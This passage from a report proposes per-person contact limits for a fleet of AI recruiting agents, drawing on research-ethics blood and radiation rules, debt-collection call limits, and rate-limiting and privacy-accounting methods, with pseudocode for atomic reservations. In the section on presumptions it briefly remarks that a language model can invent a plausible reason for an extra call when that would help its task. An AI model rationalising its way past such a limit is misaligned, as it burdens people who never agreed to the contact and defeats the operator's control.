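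This theory is about work, however, and the evidence for acceleration is mostly indirect. The four-week app study that Yan and Williams discuss found no consistent change in how burdened people felt over time, although they had agreed to take part. Reading time may even fall. Sebo probably recognised the fortieth iLands email much faster than the first, even if it was more annoying. The 0.1 in the formula is therefore only an illustration, and an operator would have to estimate its own figure.

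If the invented fleet used this surcharge for first emails from different agents, the 10-point ceiling would allow seven of them in 30 days rather than ten. The fleet shouldn't add the surcharge to follow-ups, because the 2 points for each follow-up already include some weight for repetition. The spacing of contacts also matters. Under the CFPB's comments, seven calls in one day can count against a collector even if it makes no others that week.

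### Recovery, and harms that don't fade

People also recover. HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages physical activity, decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, gave it a running measure of burden, which they call dosage:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent anything since the last decision

If the app sends nothing, the dosage halves in a little under three days. If it sends something before every decision, the dosage levels off at 20. Liao and colleagues chose 0.95 using data from an earlier trial with 37 people, in which suggestions seemed to work less well after a heavy recent dose. So 0.95 reflects how suggestions lose their effect, which may differ from how long people stay annoyed.

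Later health apps have also used responses as a guide. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, describe an app that sent reminders when a participant was likely to open it within 30 minutes. This makes sense for people who chose to join a trial, but an agent that used the same rule with strangers could end up mostly contacting those who are too polite to ignore it.

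Suppose an expert in the invented fleet has just taken on 8 points of burden, and that burden halves every 10 days. The expert would have 4 points left after 10 days, 2 after 20 and 1 after 30. Under the fleet's actual rule, all 8 points count for 30 days and then disappear. Gradual decay is probably closer to how people recover, but it removes the same share of old burden each day even if new contacts keep arriving, whereas Baethge and colleagues argue that people need a real break to recover.

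Points for some harms shouldn't expire with time. If an agent reveals an expert's home address, the expert is no safer 30 days later. A financial loss should stay on the record until the operator repays it, and a false statement should stay until the operator has corrected it with everyone who received it.

Privacy disclosures and serious injuries shouldn't be measured in points either. If disclosing an address counted as 10 points, an agent could do it once a month to anyone it hadn't otherwise contacted. Raising λ in the formula from Richens and colleagues wouldn't prevent this, because a large enough benefit would outweigh the harm at any finite λ. With λ at 99, a benefit just over 100 times the harm would be enough. The operator needs a separate rule that forbids such acts, however few points the person has borne.

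### The invented fleet's points

The following table applies these decisions to the invented fleet. One point is the burden of a first email that takes about three minutes to read and dismiss, compared with no contact from the fleet.

| Act | Points |
|---|---|
| First email from an agent | 1 |
| Follow-up email | 2 |
| Phone call that rings, answered or not | 5 |
| Notice required by law | 1 |
| Bounced email or call that doesn't connect | 0 |
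| Reply or call that the expert asked for | 0 |
| Contact with the wrong person | Usual points, charged to whoever got it |
| Disclosing private information without permission | Forbidden |

A follow-up takes no longer to read than a first email, but it puts more pressure on the expert to reply. A call gets 5 points because it needs immediate attention. Both values are guesses. The company could check them by surveying a sample of experts once about how many emails they would accept in place of one phone call.

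The company should also check how much the exact point values matter. Suppose it reviews six experts' records from a month before it introduced the limit. The column headings below give the points for an email, a follow-up and a call, in that order.

| Expert | Emails, follow-ups, calls | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 2 | 11 | 3 | 11 | 9 |
| B | 2, 4, 0 | 10 | 6 | 14 | 10 |
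| C | 2, 1, 1 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| D | 8, 0, 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| E | 3, 2, 0 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| F | 1, 0, 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

Counting every contact equally reverses the order of 7 of the 15 possible pairs, and A drops from first to fifth. Small changes to the weights affect the ranking much less. Raising a follow-up to 3 points reverses two pairs, and lowering a call to 4 reverses one and produces one tie. But even these changes affect who is over the 10-point ceiling. Only A is over it with the original weights, both A and B are with follow-ups at 3 points, and nobody is with calls at 4. F can't rank above A or C under any weights, because A and C each had at least as many contacts of every kind as F did.

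Weighting mattered much less when Zhang and colleagues ranked language models by the burden they put on customers. Replacing their weighted score with a plain count left 237 of 252 pairwise comparisons in the same order. But they were comparing one kind of contact, with burdens that ranged only from 1 to 3 units. A plain count is probably enough for a fleet that sends only emails, but one that also makes calls needs weights. If some plausible weights put a person over the ceiling and others don't, the operator should assume the person is over it, since the harm from a mistake would otherwise fall on someone who never agreed to the scale.

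## Setting the limit: size, time window and scope

The invented fleet allows each expert 10 points in any 30 days, but this report has not yet explained either number. An operator choosing such numbers can learn from the rules for people whose work already imposes on others, especially medical researchers and debt collectors. Few of the numbers in those rules apply to AI agents, but the people who wrote them had to decide how much to allow, over what period, which burdens to add together and what should happen at the limit. Some of their decisions left gaps that a fleet of agents could easily slip through.

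### Blood and radiation

In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board has to approve most medical studies on people before they begin. A single experienced reviewer can approve a study without a full board meeting if it carries no more than minimal risk and uses only procedures on a list that HHS, the US health department, published in 1998.

For blood samples, the list limits both the amount and the frequency. Researchers may take up to 550 ml in eight weeks from healthy adults who aren't pregnant and weigh at least 110 pounds (about 50 kg). For children and all other adults, the eight-week maximum is 50 ml or 3 ml per kilogram of body weight, whichever is less. A child who weighs 10 kg could give 30 ml, and anyone in this group over about 17 kg could give 50 ml. In both groups, researchers may take blood no more than twice a week.

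Researchers who want to draw more blood than this have to put the study before the full board, which can still approve it. Staying within the limits doesn't guarantee a quick review, because the reviewer also has to be satisfied that the study is low in risk. An adult who weighs 109 pounds gets an eleventh of the allowance of one who weighs 110. That difference would be hard to justify if the limits were a ban, but it is tolerable because exceeding them only leads to a closer review.

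The limit on frequency protects people from repeated needle sticks, which the limit on amount alone would allow. A researcher who took 5 ml every day for eight weeks would collect only 280 ml, about half the amount allowed for a healthy adult, but would put a needle in the person's arm 56 times. The eight-week window makes sense because a healthy body needs roughly that long to make up the loss. US blood donors generally have to wait eight weeks between donations of about half a litre.

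A weakness is that a board considers one study at a time, so someone who joined two could give 550 ml to each unless the researchers asked about other studies or checked a registry of trial volunteers.

The US Food and Drug Administration's rule on radioactive drugs in basic research, 21 CFR 361.1, limits the dose to an adult's whole body to 3 rem at one time and 5 rem in a year, and the yearly limit applies to all such studies the person takes part in combined. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and 5 rem is also the US yearly limit for people who work with radiation.) X-rays done only for the study count towards the dose. For people under 18, the limits are a tenth as high. As with blood, a study that would exceed the limits isn't banned, but it needs a fuller application.

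Researchers can use the rem to add the dose from an injection to the dose from an X-ray, much as an operator can use points to add the burden of an email to that of a phone call. The yearly window is a less suitable model because some radiation damage may last for life, which makes the year a convenient accounting period rather than a recovery time. A person could receive 5 rem a year for ten years, 50 rem in all, without exceeding the limit.

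### Who should have a lower limit

The blood and radiation rules give children lower limits because their bodies are more vulnerable. Research ethics offers other reasons for treating people differently. In the Belmont Report of 1979, which still underlies US research rules, a national commission argued that justice requires considering who benefits from research and who bears its burdens. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, poor hospital patients had served as research subjects while private patients got most of the benefit. The commission wanted researchers to check whether they were choosing people merely because they were easy to find or poorly placed to refuse.

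In its 2016 international guidelines on health research, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) similarly calls on researchers to select participants for scientific reasons, not because their social or economic position makes them easy to recruit.

Agents that search the web are prone to the same fault, because they tend to find the same easily reached people. A per-person limit caps the burden on each of these people, but doesn't stop every agent from starting with them. The Belmont commission also thought that if research involves risk and offers its subjects no treatment, researchers should first approach people who are already less burdened. This suggests a lower contact limit for people who the operator knows face heavy demands from elsewhere, such as doctors during an epidemic.

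Another reason for a lower limit is that the person has no stake in the matter. *Notice of Adoption* (2026), from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), normally allows a debt collector who is trying to find a debtor to communicate only once with anyone else, such as a relative. The collector may try again only if the relative asks for it, or if the collector reasonably believes that the first answer was wrong or incomplete and that the relative now has better information. The collector may contact the debtor several times a week. Experts in the invented example are more like the relative, since they owe the company nothing. The limits for debtors are therefore too high to copy, and are useful mainly for how they work.

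### Seven calls in seven days

Regulation F, the debt-collection rule from the US consumer finance regulator (the CFPB), sets two thresholds for phone calls to a person about a particular debt. The collector should call no more than seven times within seven consecutive days. After a phone conversation about the debt, the collector should wait seven days before calling again, counting the day of the conversation as the first. If they talk on Friday 14 August, the collector can call again on Friday 21 August.

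The second threshold is a cooldown, a period after a contact when no further contact is allowed. It serves a different purpose from the weekly total. Someone who has just talked to a collector already knows what the collector wants, so another call the next day would mostly add pressure.

The law presumes that a collector has complied with the ban on calling people repeatedly to harass them if it stays within both thresholds, and that it has violated the ban if it exceeds either. Evidence can overturn both presumptions. A collector that made only two calls might still have violated the ban if the calls came within five minutes of each other, or if the person had already said that they didn't owe the money. An eighth call might be excusable if the law required the collector to make it.

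According to DCWP, federal examiners have found collectors that made no more than seven calls in seven days but whose total contact was still excessive enough to amount to harassment.

Presumptions suit courts and regulators, who review a collector's calls afterwards and can hear its reasons. An agent has to decide before it calls, so its software needs a definite answer. A language model can also produce a plausible reason for an eighth call whenever that call would help its task. An operator should therefore make the upper threshold a firm stop for its agents. As with the presumptions, it still shouldn't take staying under the limit as proof that a contact is acceptable.

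The seven-call threshold doesn't cover emails or text messages, but the CFPB's official comments on them use reasoning close to the argument for a per-person limit. In one example, a collector makes seven unanswered calls in seven days and sends several unsolicited emails. The calls are within the threshold, and the CFPB assumes that the emails would be lawful by themselves. But it considers the calls and emails together likely to be harassment, which would break the law.

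The comment doesn't give a number, so a collector can't tell from it whether three emails would be too many, or ten, and can't program it into an automatic check. A points scale can supply a number. On the invented fleet's scale, seven calls and five emails in a week would total 40 points, four times the 30-day limit for an expert.

### Three debts, three allowances

Both of Regulation F's thresholds apply to each debt separately, so a person with several debts can get far more than seven calls a week. In the CFPB's example, a collector handling one person's medical debt and two credit card debts can make 21 unanswered calls in seven days and still have the presumption of compliance. It can count each unanswered call towards any one of the debts. The cooldown after a conversation about the medical debt doesn't prevent a call about a credit card debt the next day.

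The effect of a per-debt limit depends on what the law counts as one debt. Student loans count as one if they were under a single account number when the collector obtained them. A person with three such loans could get seven calls, while a person with three credit card debts could get 21, though each call is equally disruptive.

New York City has had a stricter limit for more than 45 years. Unless a collector knows of a reason to the contrary, it has to assume that more than two communications with a consumer in seven days are excessive, whatever the medium and however many debts are involved. DCWP adopted a replacement in February 2026. The new limit is three communications in seven days across phone, text, email and other electronic channels, including attempts such as unanswered calls, but it applies to each account separately. For someone with a single debt, this is one more contact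 a week than before. For someone with several, it is a large increase:

| Debts with one collector | Regulation F (calls per week) | New York City's old rule (contacts per week) | New York City's new rule (contacts per week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 14 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 35 | 2 | 15 |

The city had considered something closer to a per-person limit. An earlier text, shown with the changes marked in DCWP's *Proposed Rules Relating to Debt Collectors*, allowed three contacts per consumer, with a separate count for each unaffiliated creditor. Consumer advocates wanted to keep the count per consumer. Industry groups objected that this treated firms that buy debts less favourably than other collectors. DCWP decided to count contacts per account for every collector, explaining that this would help both sides manage communications about separate debts.

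Counting calls separately for each debt makes bookkeeping simpler for a collector, but that is a weak reason from the debtor's point of view. A debtor can keep two debts apart without getting twice as many calls. An operator of AI agents would be similarly tempted to count by client, project or campaign, because its records are probably organised that way already. It could then increase its allowance by dividing a project in two.

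In other respects, the city's rule is a better model than Regulation F. In its frequency limits, DCWP defines "debt collector" to include all collectors with the same employer. Ten employees pursuing the same debt therefore share three contacts a week, just as all the agents in a fleet should share one allowance. Calls, texts and emails all count toward the same limit. As Consumer Finance Monitor's *NYC's SHIELD Debt Collection Rule* (2026) points out, a collector can't run separate systems for each channel unless the systems jointly track contacts about the same debt, since one of each would use up the week's allowance.

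The city's cooldown is less well designed than Regulation F's. Once a consumer responds, the collector has to stop, but only until the end of the seven-day period that began with its first contact. If the consumer replies on the sixth day, the collector can write again two days later. Regulation F avoids this by counting the seven days from the conversation.

The city's evidence also leaves it unclear whether a limit of three contacts is better than two or four. New York City residents made 85 complaints to federal regulators about excessive contact by debt collectors in the year from December 2021, and 289 in the year from December 2024. DCWP takes this as a sign that aggressive contact is harming more people. That may be right, but complaints could also have risen because more people have debts or know where to complain. The city's limit of two contacts a week was in force throughout, but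 some collectors may have ignored it, or some people may have had several collectors, each with its own allowance. The figures do support enforcing a limit across all channels.

The new rule is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, instead of 1 September 2026 as first planned. DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2026) explains that the delay gives the department time to answer questions and collectors time to change their operations. The city postponed an earlier version several times, the last time without setting a new date, so this one could be delayed again. Until it takes effect, the limit of two contacts a week remains.

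### Limits for each event or session

Units other than debts can also multiply. *Project Hermes* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes software that checks health alerts by questioning the person who wears the sensor. In a 60-day case study with one participant, a simple program used heart-rate and sleep data to flag 47 possible migraines, of which 29 were false alarms. The software then asked the participant an average of 3.2 questions about each one before deciding whether to issue an alert, which reduced the false alarms to 2.

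Three questions about a possible migraine is a modest request, but over the 60 days the participant got about 150, or between five and six for each false alarm avoided. That may have been worthwhile, since a question takes seconds to answer and a false alarm might lead someone to take medicine they don't need. But a limit on questions per event wouldn't have controlled the total. A limit of four per event would allow 188 for 47 events, and twice as many if the program became more sensitive and flagged 94. A daily limit, which some notification systems use, would cap each day's questions however many events the program flagged.

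Two US state laws on companion chatbots, AI systems that act as a friend or partner, measure use by continuous time. California's Senate Bill 243 took effect in January 2026. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must send a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation, telling them to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to remind both adults and minors at the same interval that they aren't communicating with a human.

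Neither reminder stops the conversation. A user who talked to a chatbot for two and a half hours in the morning, again in the afternoon and again in the evening might also never get a three-hour reminder, if the operator treated each session as a new conversation. Counting the day's total, seven and a half hours, would trigger the reminder.

A reminder leaves the decision to the user, which is reasonable when the user opened the app and can close it. It would do little for a third party, such as an expert who has already received eight unwanted messages, because it would be one more unwanted message. An operator can still send the warning to its own staff, for example when an expert reaches 8 of the 10 points.

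### When an agent may go over the limit

Any limit on contact needs exceptions for messages that people need or that the law requires. Debt-collection rules list many exceptions, but not all of them are safe to copy.

New York City's new limit doesn't count posted letters, replies to a consumer, messages that fail to arrive, court documents or one message that asks for consent to electronic contact. DCWP left out letters so that collectors would still have a way to reach people. A letter doesn't interrupt someone as a phone call does, and postage discourages a collector from sending hundreds. But an agent with a budget could order letters from an online printing service as easily as it sends emails, so a fleet should give letters points. It should also count the request for consent.

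An exemption for consent can also be too broad. In another of the CFPB's examples, a consumer emails a collector to ask about repayment options and says that the collector can call. The collector makes eight unanswered calls in three days, and none counts towards the threshold because the consumer consented to them. The invented fleet avoids this by exempting only the call that an expert asked for.

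Regulation F has a narrower exception for urgent calls that an operator could adopt almost unchanged. A call above the threshold may be excusable if it gives the consumer a chance to avoid some bad effect, the effect is outside the collector's control, and time is short. Calling back immediately after a long settlement discussion is cut off can qualify, but calling about a "one-time only" discount that expires tomorrow can't if the collector could have offered the same discount all month. In the invented fleet, a warning that someone is impersonating the company to steal experts' bank details would meet all three conditions. A client's wish to fill an interview by Friday would not, because missing the deadline would hurt the client, not the expert.

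Regulation F allows a debt collector to make some contact even after a person has opted out. The collector may confirm the opt-out request by electronic message, as long as the message contains nothing else. If the person later contacts the collector through a medium they had asked it not to use, it may reply once through that medium. It may also send whatever the law requires, such as mortgage statements by post to someone who has asked for no more letters. These exceptions are sensible because each is small and none gives the collector another chance to press for payment.

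Legally required notices already count towards the hypothetical fleet's total, but its agents should be able to send them even when a notice takes a person over the limit. Optional contacts then have to wait a little longer. The operator should also forbid agents to add a sales pitch to these notices.

Having a human review every contact above the limit, as a full board reviews a large blood sample, might allow more flexibility, but it would give the experts less protection than research volunteers have. Volunteers have usually agreed to take part and can withdraw, and the board is meant to be independent of the researcher. The experts haven't agreed to anything, and a reviewer at the recruiting company has a reason to approve one more call. The company should therefore restrict exceptions to a short written list and let an employee who doesn't benefit from the interviews decide on them.

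### Choosing the invented fleet's limit

The invented company should first decide which contacts count toward the same total, because a limit of 10 points means little until then. The total should cover all 50 agents, all clients and every channel. If each client had a separate allowance, an expert who suited three clients could bear 30 points in 30 days. Agents should also avoid any channel that has no point value. Otherwise, an agent that had used up an expert's allowance could switch to text messages, which the company's scale doesn't yet include.

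To set the size, the company needs to know what a useful approach requires and what experts will put up with. A complete approach, with an email, a follow-up and a call, takes 8 points. To learn what experts will accept, the company could describe several patterns of contact to a sample of 100 and ask which they would tolerate from one company in 30 days. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Points in 30 days | Experts who would accept this |
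|---|---|
| 5 | 97 |
| 8 | 93 |
| 10 | 90 |
| 12 | 74 |
| 16 | 41 |

If the company had decided beforehand that at least 90% of experts should find the limit acceptable, it would choose 10. A limit based on the typical expert would be considerably higher, but too high for about half of the experts. Since the busiest experts may not have replied, 10 is the most this survey could justify. The company should lower the limit if refusals or complaints rise, and should give a lower limit to any expert who asks for one.

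The survey might instead have shown that 90% of experts would accept no more than 5 points. The company should then drop the phone call and send only an email and a follow-up, which together take 3 points. If it raised the limit to fit its existing routine, the limit would no longer protect anyone.

The length of the window determines how much contact can arrive at once. Limits of 10 points in 30 days and 120 points in 360 days allow the same average, a third of a point a day. But under the longer window, agents could call an expert 24 times in one week if they then left that expert alone for the rest of the period. A seven-day window at the same rate would allow only 2.3 points, which isn't enough for a single call. A 30-day window allows one complete approach but prevents two from arriving together. It may also give an expert enough time to recover, but that is a guess the company should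 check.

A 30-day window does little to limit contact over a year. Agents that used the full allowance every 30 days could place 130 points on the same expert in 365 days. If the company's projects keep drawing on the same people, it should add a yearly limit, perhaps 40 points, enough for five complete approaches.

Without cooldowns, the agents could still use all 10 points in one morning. The company could require three clear days after any contact, seven days after a conversation and 90 days after an expert declines an interview. Each cooldown should start on the day of the event and apply to all 50 agents, since an expert who has just declined one interview is unlikely to welcome a request for another from a different agent at the same company. An expert who wants no further contact should go on a suppression list, a permanent list of people no agent may approach.

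When the limit starts, the company should count contacts from the previous 30 days. Otherwise, every expert would begin with a full 10 points regardless of the contacts they had just received. New York City's limits will likewise apply no matter when collection began, according to Orrick InfoBytes' *New York City releases debt collection rule FAQs* (2026).

The company's settings would then be:

| Choice | Setting |
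|---|---|
| Size | 10 points per expert, or fewer on request |
| Window | Any 30 days |
| Counted together | All agents, clients and channels |
| Cooldowns | 3 days after any contact, 7 after a conversation, 90 after a declined interview |
| Contact that the expert asks for | 0 points, and exempt from cooldowns, but only for the contact requested |
| Notice required by law | Allowed over the limit and during cooldowns, but counted |
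| Urgent warning about a harm outside the company's control | The same, if an employee outside the recruiting team approves |
| Request for no contact | Suppression list, with exceptions only for a bare confirmation and notices required by law |

Suppose an agent emails an expert on day 1, follows up on day 5 and makes an unanswered call on day 10, for a total of 8 points. On day 14, a second agent emails on behalf of another client, which brings the total to 9. It can't follow up on day 18, because that would bring the total to 11. The company then has to send a privacy notice on day 20 and a notice about a data breach on day 22. Both go out, although the second takes the expert to 11 points. The first email drops out of the window on day 31 and the first follow-up on day 35. That leaves 8 points, so the second agent can send its follow-up. Without the two notices, it could have done so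 on day 31.

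## Keeping a running count and checking it before each act

An agent can't tell from its own messages whether an expert has room for another email, because any of the 49 other agents may have written that morning. The invented company therefore needs a burden record, a running count of the burden placed on each expert, and every agent has to check it before every act. The count is harder to keep right when several agents act at once, or when nobody is sure how much an act will burden the person.

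### From planned act to recorded burden

The software that keeps the record first lists everyone the act would affect. A calendar invitation to three experts burdens all three, and a call to a surgeon's office may burden the assistant who answers. Identifying these people can be hard. The software then estimates the burden on each person and reserves that many points. The agent acts only if the reservation succeeds, and the software corrects the entry afterwards.

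```
try_to_act(act):
    for each person p whom the act affects:
        cost[p] = the most points the act could put on p

    as one indivisible step:
        for each p:
            if p is on the suppression list or in a cooldown,
            or count[p] + cost[p] > limit[p]:
                refuse the act and stop
        for each p:
            add a reservation of cost[p] to count[p]

    perform the act

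    if the outcome is known:
        replace each reservation with the actual points
    otherwise:
        leave the reservations in place
```

Here `count[p]` covers the past 30 days and includes reservations for acts still under way. Suppose an expert's count is 4 and an agent plans a phone call, which adds 5 points. The software reserves those 5 points, so every other agent sees a count of 9 until the call ends. If the phone number is out of service, the call adds no points and the count returns to 4.

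If one of the three invited experts has no room left under the limit, the software refuses the whole invitation and reserves nothing for the other two. The agent can then propose a new invitation without that expert. The software doesn't refuse a notice required by law, but it still records the notice's points. An email's 30 days should start when it is sent, not when its points are reserved. Otherwise, an email that waits in a queue for a week will drop out of the count a week early.

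Similar software already limits what agents spend. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) compares tools that reserve money before each paid request to a language model with tools that add up the bill after each request. The second kind lets one request exceed the budget before it blocks the next. That is usually a small loss for a company, but for an expert at 10 points it could mean another phone call, which can't be undone.

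### Four ways to count

The simplest counter adds up the points in the current calendar month and resets to zero on the first of the next. Agents could then put 10 points on an expert on 31 January and 10 more on 1 February. Guan (2026), in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, describes this as the standard weakness of fixed windows, which allow double the limit around a boundary. Calendar months can even allow triple the limit, because outside leap years the 30 days from 31 January through 1 March fall in three different months, and an expert could bear 10 points in each.

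A sliding window looks back from the present instead. If act *i* put *x*ᵢ points on the expert on day *t*ᵢ, the count on day *t* is

count(*t*) = sum of *x*ᵢ over all acts with *t* − 30 < *t*ᵢ ≤ *t*

This enforces the company's rule exactly as written, but the software has to store every act separately. Guan calculates that a sliding window with a limit of 100 requests needs 800 MB for a million users, compared with 16 MB for a fixed window. The difference matters much less to a fleet that contacts people than to a busy website, because an expert can't have more than ten acts of 1 point or more in the window, apart from required notices. Storing the time and points of each act in 16 bytes would take about 160 MB for a million experts. The company should keep these details anyway, so that it can correct mistakes and answer complaints.

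The third counter, a token bucket, is common in computer networks. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a day. Each point of burden uses up a token, and an act has to wait if there are too few:

tokens now = the smaller of *b* and (tokens before + *r* × days passed)

In any period of *T* days, agents can spend up to *b* + *rT* tokens, because the bucket holds at most *b* at the start and at most *rT* arrive during the period. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* proves this bound for network traffic. With *b* = 10 and 10 tokens added every 30 days, agents could place 20 points of burden on the expert in 30 days. If no cooldown prevented it, they could phone twice on 1 June and then send an email every third day until 1 July.

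A company could keep the total to 10 by choosing *b* = 8 and adding only 2 tokens every 30 days. But after one complete approach of 8 points, the bucket would take 120 days to refill. In the long run, the fleet could add only about 24 points a year, although the company's yearly limit allows 40.

The fourth counter lets old burden fade. If the burden halves every *h* days and *d* days have passed since the last update, then

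new sum = old sum × 2^(−*d*/*h*) + points for the new act

The software needs to store only one number for each person and the date it last changed. The HeartSteps dosage is a counter of this kind. With a ceiling *L* on the sum and a half-life of *h* days, the most that agents can add in *T* days is *L* × (1 + *T* ln 2 / *h*). If *L* is 10 and the half-life is 10 days, a person at the ceiling recovers about 0.7 points a day, and agents can add points at that rate. Over 30 days, agents can add almost 31 points, including the 10 that first bring the person to the ceiling.

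| Counter, each with a ceiling of 10 | Stored for each person | Most points in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar month | Total and month | 20, or 30 around February |
| Sliding 30-day window | Time and points of every act | 10 |
| Token bucket, 10 tokens added per 30 days | Balance and time of last change | 20 |
| Fading sum, 10-day half-life | Sum and time of last change | Almost 31 |

The invented company should use the sliding window, because it can then promise experts a limit of 10 points in any 30 days. An expert can also check the window by counting the past month's emails and calls, whereas few people would work out a fading sum. A fading sum may describe recovery better, and a company with good evidence for the half-life could adopt one, but it couldn't make the same promise.

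The software can require every act to fit both the 30-day limit and the yearly limit of 40 points. Networks often control traffic similarly, with one token bucket that limits bursts and another that limits the average rate.

### Two agents that check at the same moment

Suppose an expert has 8 points and two agents each plan a follow-up worth 2 points. The first agent reads the count and finds that 8 + 2 is within the limit. Before it records its follow-up, the second agent also reads 8 and reaches the same conclusion. Both write to the expert, who ends up with 12 points.

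The record may not even show this, because if each agent calculates the new total itself and saves it, both save 10. In Guan's example of a request counter, two requests both read 31 and both save 32, although the correct total is 33.

Many databases can add 2 to a stored number without losing anyone else's addition. The record would then correctly show 12, but the expert would still get both follow-ups. To prevent this, the software has to check the limit and add the reservation in one atomic step, so that no other agent can read or change the count partway through. The first agent then raises the count from 8 to 10. The second finds that 10 + 2 is over the limit, so the expert gets only one follow-up.

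Khan tested this race condition on AI agents sharing a spending budget. The agents overspent in all 30 runs when they checked the balance first and recorded their spending later, but in none when the counter was properly locked. Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of AI agents overrunning their budgets.

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, prove that atomic reservations keep spending within a budget however many agents share it and whatever the timing. The proof carries over to one expert's points. The claim is that

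settled points + reserved points ≤ limit

The claim is true of an expert whom no agent has contacted. The software adds a reservation only if the claim would stay true. Settling an act replaces its reservation with the same number of points or fewer, and old acts leaving the window can only lower the total. Only the notices and urgent warnings that the company deliberately lets through can make the claim false.

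Cooldowns need the same protection. If an expert has 2 points and has heard nothing for a week, two agents could each find that an email is allowed and send it within the same minute. The total would be only 4 points, but the expert would not get the three clear days between contacts. The software should therefore treat an open reservation as a contact.

The proof covers only acts that share a count. Wei and Xiong point out that if a goal is split into *n* tasks, each with its own budget *B*, the tasks can together spend *nB*, much as a collector with three debts gets three allowances. They solve this with one rolling budget that covers all the tasks. However, they attach it to the person or company that authorizes the agents, and Khan's budgets protect whoever pays the bill. A contact limit needs a budget for each person contacted.

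An operator could divide the allowance among agents in advance instead of keeping a shared record, but each share may be too small to use. If 50 agents split 10 points equally, each gets a fifth of a point, which isn't enough for one email. The approach works for money, which divides easily. Khan's software can split a budget into smaller ones, and the programming language prevents an agent from copying its share or spending it twice.

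### A separate budget for each person's data

Privacy researchers have worked on a closely related problem. Each time an organisation publishes a statistic about a group, it may reveal a little about every member, and the small disclosures add up. Differential privacy limits these disclosures by adding random noise, so that the published result would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. A person's privacy loss measures how much their data changes the probabilities of the possible results.

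The usual method charges everyone for the worst case. If an analysis could cost somebody 1 unit, everybody's total rises by 1, even though most people may have lost almost nothing. Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, instead keep a separate total for each person. Let ρₜ(*i*) be the loss that analysis *t* would cause person *i*. Their filter includes that person's data only if

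ρ₁(*i*) + ρ₂(*i*) + … + ρₜ(*i*) ≤ *B*

where *B* is the budget and any earlier analysis that left the person out counts as zero. Because the sum includes the analysis about to run, the filter drops the data before the total crosses the budget. The analysis then goes ahead with everyone else.

For example, each day an app might publish a noisy count of the users who took part in an activity. Only those who took part that day lose any privacy. If the budget covers 10 such losses, the app would have to stop publishing after 10 days under worst-case accounting. With individual accounting, somebody who takes part once every 20 days can stay in the data for about 200 days, while somebody who takes part daily drops out after 10.

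Feldman and Zrnic prove that the sequence of results then satisfies Rényi differential privacy with budget *B*. This means that including or leaving out any one person's data changes the probabilities of the published results by at most *B*, measured by Rényi divergence. This holds for any number of analyses, even if the analyst chooses each one after seeing the earlier results. Agents similarly decide whether to call after seeing whether an expert replied.

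Adding up ordinary points obviously works whatever the agents decide, but adding up privacy losses needed a proof, because each person's losses depend on earlier results that were themselves random. Later work has refined how these losses are measured. For example, *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) also gives each data point its own budget, but can account for losses more tightly in return for an approximate guarantee.

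Feldman and Zrnic also note that people could run the filter themselves, with each person's device refusing to answer once their budget is used up. An expert's email program could do something similar, counting messages from every company, not just one fleet. It could hide an eleventh email, but it couldn't stop a phone from ringing unless it also controlled the phone.

### When the burden is only an estimate

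The privacy guarantee holds only if no loss is underestimated. Analysts can meet that condition because they choose how much noise to add and then calculate the loss with a formula, but nobody has such a formula for how much an email burdens a stranger.

Khan's spending cap rests on a similar condition. If every reservation is at least as large as the true cost, then

total true cost ≤ total reserved ≤ limit

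If the true burden of each act can be 1.5 times the estimate, a person's total burden can reach 1.5 times the limit without the software reporting a breach.

An agent may not know in advance how a person will be contacted. Suppose it asks an outside scheduling service to arrange an interview with an expert, and the service might email, phone, or do both. The software can reserve 6 points, enough for an email and a call, and correct the entry when the service reports back. Mistakes in the point values themselves are harder to allow for. The software can guarantee that no expert gets more than 10 points, but 10 points may burden some experts more than others.

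A running count can be too low for many people even if the burden estimates are right on average. Suppose each email places an average burden of 1 point, with a standard deviation of half a point and independent errors. Ten emails then average 10 points in total, so roughly half of the experts who get ten will bear more than that.

The company could add a safety margin by multiplying every estimate by 1.25, which would allow eight emails instead of ten. The true burden would then average 8 points, and the chance of it exceeding 10 would fall to about 8%. A complete approach estimated at 8 points would still just fit within the limit. But the margin does less for people whose burden the company consistently underestimates. An expert who finds every contact 1.5 times as burdensome as the average person does would bear 12 points from the eight emails, which is still over the limit.

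Khan's results give some idea of how much reserved money a margin leaves unused. For Anthropic's models, the worst underestimate Khan observed was by a factor of 1.88, so the software doubled its estimates. In one test, raising the margin from 1 to 3 cut the share of reserved money that agents used from 60.1% to 30.4%. No run went over budget at any of the margins, so the larger margins had no benefit in that test.

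When the software sets aside money, it can return the unused part once the bill arrives. An expert doesn't send a bill for attention, so the company usually can't learn that an email took less effort than it assumed. It can return points for a bounced email or a call that didn't connect, but most of the margin permanently reduces how much contact it can make. That reduction is reasonable when the company doesn't know the actual effort, and better surveys would let it use a smaller margin.

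### A limit on the average rate of harm

Some methods guarantee an average rather than a result for each person. *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) presents one for people who solve problems in conversation with an AI system. In each round, the person lists some possible answers and the AI replies with its own list. In the paper's experiments, counterfactual harm occurs when the person's list includes the right answer but the AI's list omits it, which might lead the person to abandon it.

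After each problem, the method adjusts a threshold, τ, that controls how readily the AI keeps the person's answers on its list:

new τ = the larger of 0 and (old τ + η × (*E* − ε))

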